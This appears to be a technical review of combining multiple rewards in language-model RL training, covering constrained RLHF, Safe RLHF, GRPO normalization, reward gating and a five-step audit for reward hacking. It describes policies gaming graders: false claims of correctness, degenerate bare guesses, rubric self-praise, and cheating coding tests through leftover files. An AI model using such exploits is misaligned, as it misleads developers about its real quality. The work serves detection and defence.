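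A KL penalty can stop the cycling. If the four replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the constraint is met when λ is about 0.66. The optimal policy then gives reply Q 77% of the time and reply R 15%. R, the bare guess, remains because the constraint applies to average correctness, so Q's surplus offsets some guesses. Excluding R entirely requires a constraint on each reply, which is a gate.

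If no policy can reach a threshold, the multiplier keeps growing until that reward outweighs everything else, including the KL penalty. Developers therefore often cap the multipliers, but the policy may then miss the threshold.

### Stopping where a reward stops tracking quality

Constraints can also keep a reward from going too high. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how similar a reply's wording was to a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The paper used an average of other text-quality measures as its measure of true quality, which first rose and then fell as training raised either reward.

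The team looked for the pair of reward values at which quality peaked. This pair differed from the peaks for each reward separately because the rewards were correlated. Their best method used the joint peak as the target for both rewards and otherwise kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model. Its multipliers could become negative, so training pushed a reward back down when it overshot its target.

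This method achieved higher final quality than a fixed weighted sum when both had ten preliminary runs for choosing their settings. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. The method needs accurate targets, since targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the targets during a single run, but every version requires some measurements of true quality.

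How the multipliers are limited also matters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tried the method with a learned reward model and found that the limiting function made the multipliers respond so slowly that they stayed high after the policy had met its target. The researchers replaced the function with a simple cut-off.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

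*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of constraints in language-model training. It trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on separate judgments of harmfulness. It then trains the policy to maximize average reward while keeping average cost below a limit, adjusting the multiplier on the cost during training. After three rounds of this training, human evaluators rated Alpaca-7B both more helpful and less harmful.

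*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that training the policy and the multiplier together is more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF. Moskovitz and colleagues also note that this kind of training guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies it passes through, as in the cycle between Q and R. But *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that averaging the parameters of large models is not possible.

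It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit. In the brevity example, any penalty above 0.43 per unit of missing correctness gives the same best policy, so the developer doesn't have to find an exact weight. That policy still guesses one time in seven, because the penalty also depends on the average. The 2026 paper on last-iterate convergence keeps the multipliers but changes how they are updated so that the final policy itself converges.

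Other successors strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and adds a statistical guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which makes it harder for many harmless replies to offset a few dangerous ones. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

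*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reverses the roles, maximizing safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. In a test with two candidate responses per prompt, the starting policy's average helpfulness score was 0.239 below the required level. Training reduced the shortfall to 0.0006, and on new prompts there was none. The safety score also rose, from −1.90 to −1.60. Both scores came from learned reward models, so the test shows that the method can satisfy a constraint on a proxy, but not that people would find the responses more helpful or safer.

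### Meeting a constraint by fooling the grader

A constraint on a proxy requires only a high enough score. Suppose a bare guess adds the words "as a full calculation confirms", and the grader wrongly raises its correctness score to 0.7. With a brevity score of 0.95, the guess beats Q under the rule that previously chose Q. Maximizing brevity favours the shortest reply that passes, and a reply that passes because of a false claim can be shorter than one that solves the problem.

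Adapting the multiplier can make this worse. While the score is below its threshold, the multiplier rises, which increases the pressure to improve the score by any available route. For harmlessness, one easy route is to refuse. Refusals to discuss the health benefits of yogurt, which the harmlessness model rewarded, would also have helped satisfy a constraint based on that model.

With a threshold, an extreme overestimate earns no more than a score that just passes. But a reply still gets full credit if an error moves it across the threshold. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the risky questions mentioned earlier, reports that Safe RLHF shifted the distribution of cost-model scores downwards. The training should have this effect, but the same shift could appear if the policy had learned to exploit errors in the cost model. The human ratings in *Safe RLHF* are stronger evidence.

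### A gate around the reliable range

A gate can test whether the scores are reliable instead of whether they are high. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, apply this idea to drug design with a method called DyRAMO. Separate models predict each property of a molecule, and each is reliable only for molecules similar to its training data. The reward is

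(v₁^w₁ × … × vₙ^wₙ)^(1/(w₁ + … + wₙ)) if sᵢ ≥ ρᵢ for every i, and 0 otherwise.

Here vᵢ is how desirable the predicted value of property i is, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. sᵢ is the molecule's similarity to the closest molecule in predictor i's training data, and ρᵢ is the required similarity. If the molecule meets the required similarity for every predictor, its reward is the weighted geometric mean of the vᵢ. Otherwise its reward is zero, however desirable its predicted values are.

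Setting the thresholds is the main difficulty. The gate admits unreliable predictions if they are too low, and there may be no molecule that satisfies them all if they are too high. DyRAMO runs the design process with different combinations of thresholds and favours those that allow both strict thresholds and high rewards. It uses Bayesian optimization to choose each new combination based on the earlier results. In one search of 40 trials, Bayesian optimization reached an overall score of about 0.38, while random choices stayed between 0 and 0.2.

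The team looked for molecules that block EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target, are stable in the body and can cross cell membranes. The thresholds were 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for crossing membranes. The predicted values rose both with and without the gate. The molecules designed with the gate shared a characteristic structure with known EGFR drugs, while those designed without it were very different from known drugs and from the training data.

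Some of this contrast is built in, because the gate requires similarity to known molecules. In a better test, the team removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, and DyRAMO still rediscovered one of them, gefitinib. They did not make and test the new molecules, so the true quality of the designs on either side of the comparison is unknown.

The gate also becomes harder to use with more properties. With 13 properties, most of the chosen thresholds were low. Similarity isn't a perfect guide to reliability either, since a small change in a molecule's structure can greatly change its activity.

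### What to do with candidates that fail

DyRAMO's zero is a penalty because its reward can't go below zero. If rewards can be negative, zero may be better than the score a candidate would otherwise get. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, describe how such a gate failed. They used GRPO to train a model that designs crystals, with rewards for stability, novelty and variety. The stability score compares a crystal with known competing materials, so it means little when there are few of them. The team therefore gave crystals with fewer than 12 close competitors an advantage of zero and left them out of the group's average.

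Since GRPO gives below-average candidates a negative advantage, training favoured crystals outside the gate over poor ones inside it. The share of crystals outside the gate rose from 19% to 58%, almost entirely because of crystals made of a single element, such as magnesium atoms packed in a different way. The benchmark counted many of these single-element crystals as new materials, and they made up 53.5% of the run's apparent discoveries.

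Giving every single-element crystal a reward of −1 cut this to 0.4%. The benchmark counted 45.5% of all generated crystals as discoveries, compared with 37.6% without the fix and 13.4% before training. The team checked 67 stability claims about crystals with enough competitors against more exact physical calculations, and 63 agreed. But 23.5% of the final discoveries still had too few competitors for a reliable claim.

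For drug design, Medina and Janet (2026) tested two softer alternatives to a sharp cut-off in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*. One includes the reliability of each prediction as another score in the geometric mean. The other leaves the reward unchanged but gives molecules with uncertain predictions less influence on training.

In one experiment, a predictor trained on 800 molecules supplied the reward, and a model trained on about 36,000 stood in for the truth. Without either remedy, the predictor overestimated activity by about 0.9 units on a logarithmic scale, and the gap widened during training. Reducing the influence of uncertain molecules gave the most true successes and the fewest false ones. Adding reliability to the reward kept the predictions closer to the larger model's, but found about as many successes as ordinary training. Overall, the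 paper reports that accounting for uncertainty raised the share of predicted successes that were real from 50% to as much as 75%.

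## Testing a combined reward before and during training

A rule that ranks four example replies correctly can still fail in training, because training changes which replies the policy writes. In the fullest side-by-side test of combination rules, Li and colleagues trained the same models on correctness plus one extra reward and varied only how the two were combined. Only one of their rules ever compares replies by dominance, so Pareto selection serves mainly as a comparison here.

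### An easy reward against a hard one

A small mathematical model has two pass-or-fail rewards, one for correctness and one for brevity. A policy can write three kinds of response: a guess, a worked solution, or something that earns neither reward. A guess is always brief, and it is also correct with probability η. A solution earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns only the correctness reward with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ. Here η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ is the success rate of a serious attempt.

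Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, and the developer really values correctness nine times as much as brevity.

| Response | Chance of being correct | Chance of being brief | Expected sum | True reward (0.9 × correct + 0.1 × brief) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Solution | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

The sum favours the guess by 0.09. This is the chance that a solution earns nothing, (1 − η)(1 − ρ).

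The theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike, never gives a lower score for earning more, and gives a higher score for earning one reward than for earning neither. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates eventually lead the policy to produce only guesses, whatever its initial mix of responses. In one calculation, the policy started with 45% solutions, 5% guesses and 50% worthless responses. Solutions became more common at first and the true reward rose, but guesses then increased to 99% of responses after about 10,000 updates.

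The proof follows the average update and leaves out the randomness of real training. The takeover can also be extremely slow, taking about a million updates in one case. For the plain sum, the result is unsurprising because the guess has the higher expected sum. GRPO can cancel weights that would otherwise seem to avoid the problem, such as 0.9 and 0.1, which give the solution 0.83 and the guess 0.19.

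### When a small weight has no effect

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on brevity when no response in a group is correct, as in the earlier example with four wrong answers. In a group of eight wrong responses, two of them brief, each brief one gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the weight is 0.001 or 1, so the policy learns to be brief just as strongly in both cases. Groups with no correct response are common on hard problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B failed all four attempts on 92% of the test problems.

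Li and colleagues calculated how large the weight on brevity can be, relative to the weight on correctness, before guesses score higher than correct responses. The table assumes that no response can be both correct and brief.

| Success rate ρ | Without dividing by the standard deviation (Dr. GRPO) | GRPO, starting with 85% solutions | GRPO, starting with 60% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
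| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none as low as 0.001 |

GRPO tolerates larger weights than Dr. GRPO on problems where solutions usually succeed, but much smaller ones on hard problems, and perhaps none at all. Since a training set contains problems of varying difficulty, the same weight may be safe for some and useless for others.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found the same cancellation in an agent doing simulated household tasks, with a small extra reward for predicting what it would observe next. At every weight Wang tried for this reward (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), the agent's success rate fell to 1% or less, while in the collapsed runs its predictions became almost perfect. Removing only the division by the standard deviation returned the success rate to that of ordinary training.

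This suggests combining a small weight with Dr. GRPO. Li and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, where their theory predicts it will fail, so their experiments don't rule out this combination.

### The same models under different rules

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on difficult maths problems for 500 steps, with responses limited to 512 tokens. One extra reward went to responses under 200 tokens, and the other, which imitated a faulty grader, went to negative final answers. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer.

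Li and colleagues compared existing rules with their own, trust-anchored gating. It chooses one reward as the anchor, here correctness, and pays

anchor × (1 + λ × extra reward) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a wrong response gets a reward of 0, a correct but long one gets 0.5, and a correct and brief one gets 1. This is the same idea as the conditional length reward in *GDPO*, with an added procedure for choosing the anchor.

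The table shows pass@4, the share of held-out problems on which at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answers, 1.7B | Negative answers, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 extra | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
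| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| MO-GRPO (separate normalization) | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| PG-OT (distance from the Pareto front) | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, most of the older rules produced responses of about nine tokens, just long enough for a bare answer. Gating kept most of the accuracy. Compared with training on correctness alone, it shortened the 4B model's responses from 310 tokens to 175 and lowered the accuracy of a single attempt from 50.3% to 43.8%.

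Unlike the other methods, PG-OT uses Pareto comparison. The version tested here finds the Pareto front within each group of responses and penalizes responses off the front by their squared distance from it. If a group contains a correct long solution and a wrong short guess, but nothing both correct and short, neither dominates the other, so both are on the front and get the same top score. If nothing in the group is correct, the short guess is alone on the front. Pareto selection therefore protects a degenerate specialist while the language model is training, and the model learned to produce little besides short guesses.

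The Lagrangian rule maximized correctness while requiring at least half the responses to earn the extra reward. Once the policy met that requirement, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone. By then the policy wrote almost nothing but bare answers, and with the brevity reward it never recovered. The result is limited because the experiment did not test the opposite arrangement, which maximizes brevity while requiring a minimum level of correctness.

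A KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. With the equal-weight sum, a coefficient of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, a coefficient of 1 prevented nearly all learning, and no values in between were tested.

Some combinations did better than the theory might suggest. With the negative-answer reward on the 4B model, the 0.9/0.1 weighting almost matched training on correctness alone. On the 1.7B model, however, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 led to nearly 100% negative answers. Llama models trained on easier problems often learned to reason within the brevity reward's 128-token limit. On Llama-3.1-8B, both the sum and the minimum kept single-attempt accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, close to gating's 0.627 but well below the 0.766 from training on correctness alone.

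The rules also failed on programming tasks. When the extra reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, summing the rewards reduced the 4B model's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, while gating kept it at 0.595. When the extra reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did, summing reduced pass@4 to 0.108. Many of the resulting programs exited immediately.

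### Why the minimum failed

The theorem doesn't cover the minimum, because a wrong but brief response earns no more than one that is neither correct nor brief. With pass-or-fail rewards, the minimum is 1 when a response is both correct and brief, and 0 otherwise. A correct 300-token solution therefore earns 0 because it is too long, while a bare guess earns 1 whenever it happens to be right.

On the 4B model, the policy trained on the minimum gave answers that were both correct and brief 20.5% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the policy trained on correctness alone. Guessing was therefore an improvement as measured by the minimum. But the policy trained with gating reached 33.2%, so it scored higher on the minimum than the policy trained to maximize it.

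Guessing was therefore a local optimum under the minimum, and the better policy would have scored higher if training had found it. Gating probably avoided this problem because it gives half credit for a correct long answer, so the policy can learn to solve a problem first and to do it briefly later. Better search would not have prevented the collapse under the sum, because the collapsed policy has a higher total than the gated one.

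With negative answers, the minimum could reward a response only on the 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative. The smaller model learned slowly from these few rewards and reached 0.387. The larger model learned to give negative answers to 76% of all problems.

### How far these results apply

The extra rewards were artificial and had sharp cut-offs. For example, a 199-token answer earned full brevity credit and a 201-token answer earned none. A reward that rises gradually as answers get shorter might have led the policies towards shorter solutions without the jump to bare guesses.

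The 512-token limit probably made the task harder too. The untrained 4B model averaged 497 tokens per response, so it must often have hit the limit before answering. Correct answers were therefore scarce at the start, and a small weight stops working when they are scarce.

Gating also needs one goal that clearly comes first and a reliable way to check it. That is realistic for maths with an answer key, but less so for balancing helpfulness against harmlessness. Within these limits, other work supports gating. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that received extra rewards for citing evidence and avoiding waste even when its answers were wrong. Multiplying those rewards by a measure of correctness fixed this. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes sudden drops in both length and accuracy when developers add length penalties to GRPO, and favours rewarding brevity only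 in correct answers.

Adding a gate does not make the extra reward's weight, λ, meaningful again. If all eight responses in a group are correct and two are brief, each brief one still gets an advantage of 1.73, whatever λ is. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) derives this effect for a gated bonus that never exceeded 0.05. The gate was agreement with the majority answer, so a group whose responses all gave the same wrong answer would also pass. Tuning λ made little difference in the maths tests, where single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4.

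No rule in these experiments was reliable enough to use without testing. Developers can run the first two tests below before combining the rewards, and the others during training.

### Step 1: train briefly on each reward alone

If an extra reward has an easy shortcut, training on that reward alone should push the policy into unusual behaviour. To measure this, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps. They then sampled each copy's responses to 256 held-out prompts and used them to calculate its drift, the per-token KL divergence from the starting model.

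The extra rewards made the policy drift 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness reward did in the maths tests, and 12 to 21 times as far in the programming tests. The method uses the reward that causes the least drift as the anchor, which was correctness every time.

Drift has to be measured on text written by the trained copy. Suppose 5% of the copy's responses are of a new kind that the starting model writes once in a million responses. The drift per response is then at least 0.49 when measured on the copy's text, but it can be as low as 0.05 on the starting model's text, which almost never contains the new behaviour. On the 4B model, measuring on the starting model's text wrongly ranked brevity below correctness, at 0.15 versus 0.68.

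High drift is a reason to look more closely at a reward, but it doesn't prove that the reward is bad. For example, a reward for answering in Japanese should move an English-speaking model a long way. Low drift doesn't prove that a reward is good either, because a broken reward that gives every response the same score would cause no drift, and the method would choose it as the anchor. Developers who already know which goal comes first should keep that goal as the anchor and use drift only as a warning.

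### Step 2: read the highest-scoring outputs for each reward

The next step is to find out which behaviors raise each reward. Random samples can miss rare exploits. In an audit of 4,352 agent runs, *Occamy-1.0* (2026) found four confirmed cases of reward hacking, all on the same task. At that rate, a random sample of 100 runs would have about a 9% chance of including at least one. The audit therefore looked for warning signs, such as an unusually high reward for little work.

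Xiaomi's report on its *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) models describes a more thorough check. An AI agent attempted each coding task four times. A second agent read the attempts, independently judged which were correct and compared its judgments with the rewards. Passing attempts that it judged wrong suggested that the tests were too weak, and failing attempts that it judged correct suggested that the tests were too strict or had malfunctioned.

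Xiaomi also had an agent search for ways to cheat. The agent started from tricks seen in early experiments, such as recovering a solution from leftover files, and found many others that had not appeared in training. The team fixed these and reran the agent, repeating the process until it found no more. A search like this can expose behaviour that the policy would rarely try before training.

Checking once is not enough, because some shortcuts appear late. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in a reward to see when a policy would start exploiting them. The reward was based on a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks for each response. They added a bonus of 0.5 for a useless feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus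 in six of eight experiments.

Blessings and favoured words took hold after 68 to 116 steps, but self-praise took 460 and 478 steps. At the start of training, blessings and favoured words were about as common in good responses as in poor ones. Self-praise was rarer in good responses, so a reward for real quality discouraged it at first. A 300-step trial of the combined reward would have ended before self-praise took hold.

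It also helps to compare early outputs with late ones, because a response that praises itself may look harmless until the reader notices that every high-scoring response now does the same. An AI agent that made this comparison, without knowing which fault was present, located the start of the hacking to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined steps individually each missed three of the six cases.

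### Step 3: plot every reward separately

The total reward can rise while correctness collapses. On the 1.7B model, the policy trained on correctness alone scored 0.31 for correctness and 0.11 for brevity on held-out problems, a sum of 0.42. The policy trained on the sum of both rewards scored 0.12 and 1.00, a sum of 1.12. Its total was much higher even though it had lost most of its ability to solve problems. By plotting each reward separately, Li and colleagues could see the extra reward rise first and correctness fall afterwards.

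Developers should also count how often responses earn both rewards. Even with gating, 70.5% of the 4B model's responses were brief but only 33.2% were both brief and correct, so more than half of the brief ones were wrong. The gate gave these wrong responses no credit, but the model still produced them.

Gated rewards need particular care, because a gated brevity reward rises whenever correctness does. *CONCUR* (2026) compared gated rewards with correctness rewards on every training batch. In maths, coding and instruction following, the cosine similarity between their standardized scores was at least 0.75 over the first 20 steps, where 1 means they carry identical information. A plot of brevity among correct responses only would show whether the policy is learning brevity as well as correctness.

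Under GRPO, it is also useful to plot the share of groups with no correct response and how much each extra reward varies within those groups. Together, these curves show how often an extra reward may be setting the direction of training by itself. Wang built a warning rule on this kind of variation. It flagged all three collapses in a held-out set of runs, 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs.

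The plots have to continue until training ends. When Li and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B on the sum of correctness and negative answers, its accuracy matched that of the correctness-only model for most of the run, then collapsed to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the correctness-only model.

### Step 4: compare with a measure that training never uses

To detect an error in the rewards themselves, the developer needs another measure, such as human ratings, a stronger judge or a test with known answers, because separate curves can't show it.

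In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had two judges grade its answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. One judge supplied the training reward, and the other was a stronger model from a different family that cost 20 times as much. Both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

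The gap between the judges' scores is weak evidence on its own, because one judge may simply be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness would not make one curve fall while the other rises. The divergence could still come from the stronger judge if it made more errors as the policy's style changed. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the outputs, which had become more repetitive and formulaic.

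Their remedy removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no single criterion is always worth exploiting. In the later part of training, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points on the medical questions and 7 on science questions. Scores still declined, though. On the science questions, the 8B model fell 16.4 to 18 points from its peak with the remedy, compared with 21.5 points without it.

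The same idea often failed when Li and colleagues applied it to their two rewards, dropping the extra reward from half of the groups. On the 4B model, single-attempt accuracy was 20.3% when the extra reward was for brevity and 48.8% when it was for negative answers, compared with 50.3% for correctness alone. Leaving out one of many criteria at random seems to offer little protection when the model can still earn a single easy reward in half of the groups.

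The extra measure must also be able to detect the kind of error that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated faults in a rubric from mistakes in applying it. To measure the mistakes in applying it, they calculated the share of criteria newly passed since the previous checkpoint that three stronger judges all rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

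The weak judge's mistakes followed a pattern. It often accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but far fewer of them. A person reading high-scoring outputs can look for these errors.

The team then had the three strong judges compare the trained model with the starting model, using answers from the run with the strong training judge. The judges chose the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness.

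A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. A rubric is usually a weighted sum of many small rewards, and a policy can earn the easy ones by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. A new judge using the same rubric can catch the old judge's mistakes, but it will still miss whatever the rubric omits. Developers therefore need at least one evaluation that does not use the rubric.

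Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning sign that needs no extra judge. They showed the trained model the rubric, let it write responses, and measured how much less likely the same model would be to write them without seeing the rubric. This difference should shrink as the model learns to meet the rubric unaided. It tracked the stronger judges' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 over training, and stopped shrinking at about the time those scores peaked. But this measure can't detect anything missing from the rubric.

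A measure is no longer independent once its results affect training. During training, *MiMo-V2.6* sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. This should discourage hacking, but it also favours hacks that the confirming system misses, so the final check should use a measure that wasn't part of training.

### Step 5: increase the search pressure

A combined reward may look sound when a policy is only lightly optimized against it, but fail under stronger optimization. Best-of-n sampling can test for this without training the policy. The developer generates a large pool of responses to each prompt, draws n of them, picks the one with the highest combined reward, and scores it with the independent measure. Repeating this with larger n shows whether the independent score levels off or falls while the combined reward keeps rising.

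There is no need to generate new responses for every n. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) generates 256 per prompt and ranks them from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. If the developer draws n of N responses at random, the response with rank i is the best of them with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's independent score by this probability gives the average result for that n.

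The four replies P, Q, R and S can serve as a small pool, with correctness as the independent measure. The table compares a plain sum of the three scores with the faulty version, which scores brevity from 0 to 10.

| Replies drawn (n) | Plain sum | Correctness | Faulty sum | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 | 0.63 | 7.23 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 0.82 | 8.98 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 0.83 | 9.93 | 0.28 |
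| 4 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 10.40 | 0.10 |

Both sums rise with n, as any score must when it is used to make the selection. Under the plain sum, correctness improves and then levels off, with a slight drop when Q replaces P. Correctness falls from the start under the faulty sum because R is chosen more and more often.

Real reward models show similar patterns. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with n up to 405. The standard model gave its chosen responses the highest scores of the three, but a separate, stronger model rated those responses lowest. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used pools of 8,192 responses and found that the best true gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, so collecting more preference data helps, but slowly.

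The search method matters as well as the strength of the search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exact results for a policy with only a few possible outputs. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first. As unrestricted optimization of this proxy gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. A second proxy overrates an output that is already common, and even a restricted search with a very small budget lowers the true reward to 0.04. A developer who tests only under strong optimization could miss the point where the true reward starts to fall.

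Best-of-n can find only responses that the starting model sometimes writes. About 1% of the untrained Qwen3-4B's answers to the maths problems were under 200 tokens, so a pool of 256 would usually contain a few, but it would probably not contain an exploit that occurs once in a million responses. Best-of-n also can't detect the cancelled weights, because it doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it would always choose a correct long solution over a wrong short guess, even though GRPO might still train the policy to guess.

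The developer therefore also needs to do a short joint training run with the intended algorithm. They can increase the optimization pressure by lowering the KL penalty or training for longer, and stop where the independent score peaks. That score may overstate the quality of the model it was used to choose, so the final evaluation should use new prompts and, if possible, a different judge.
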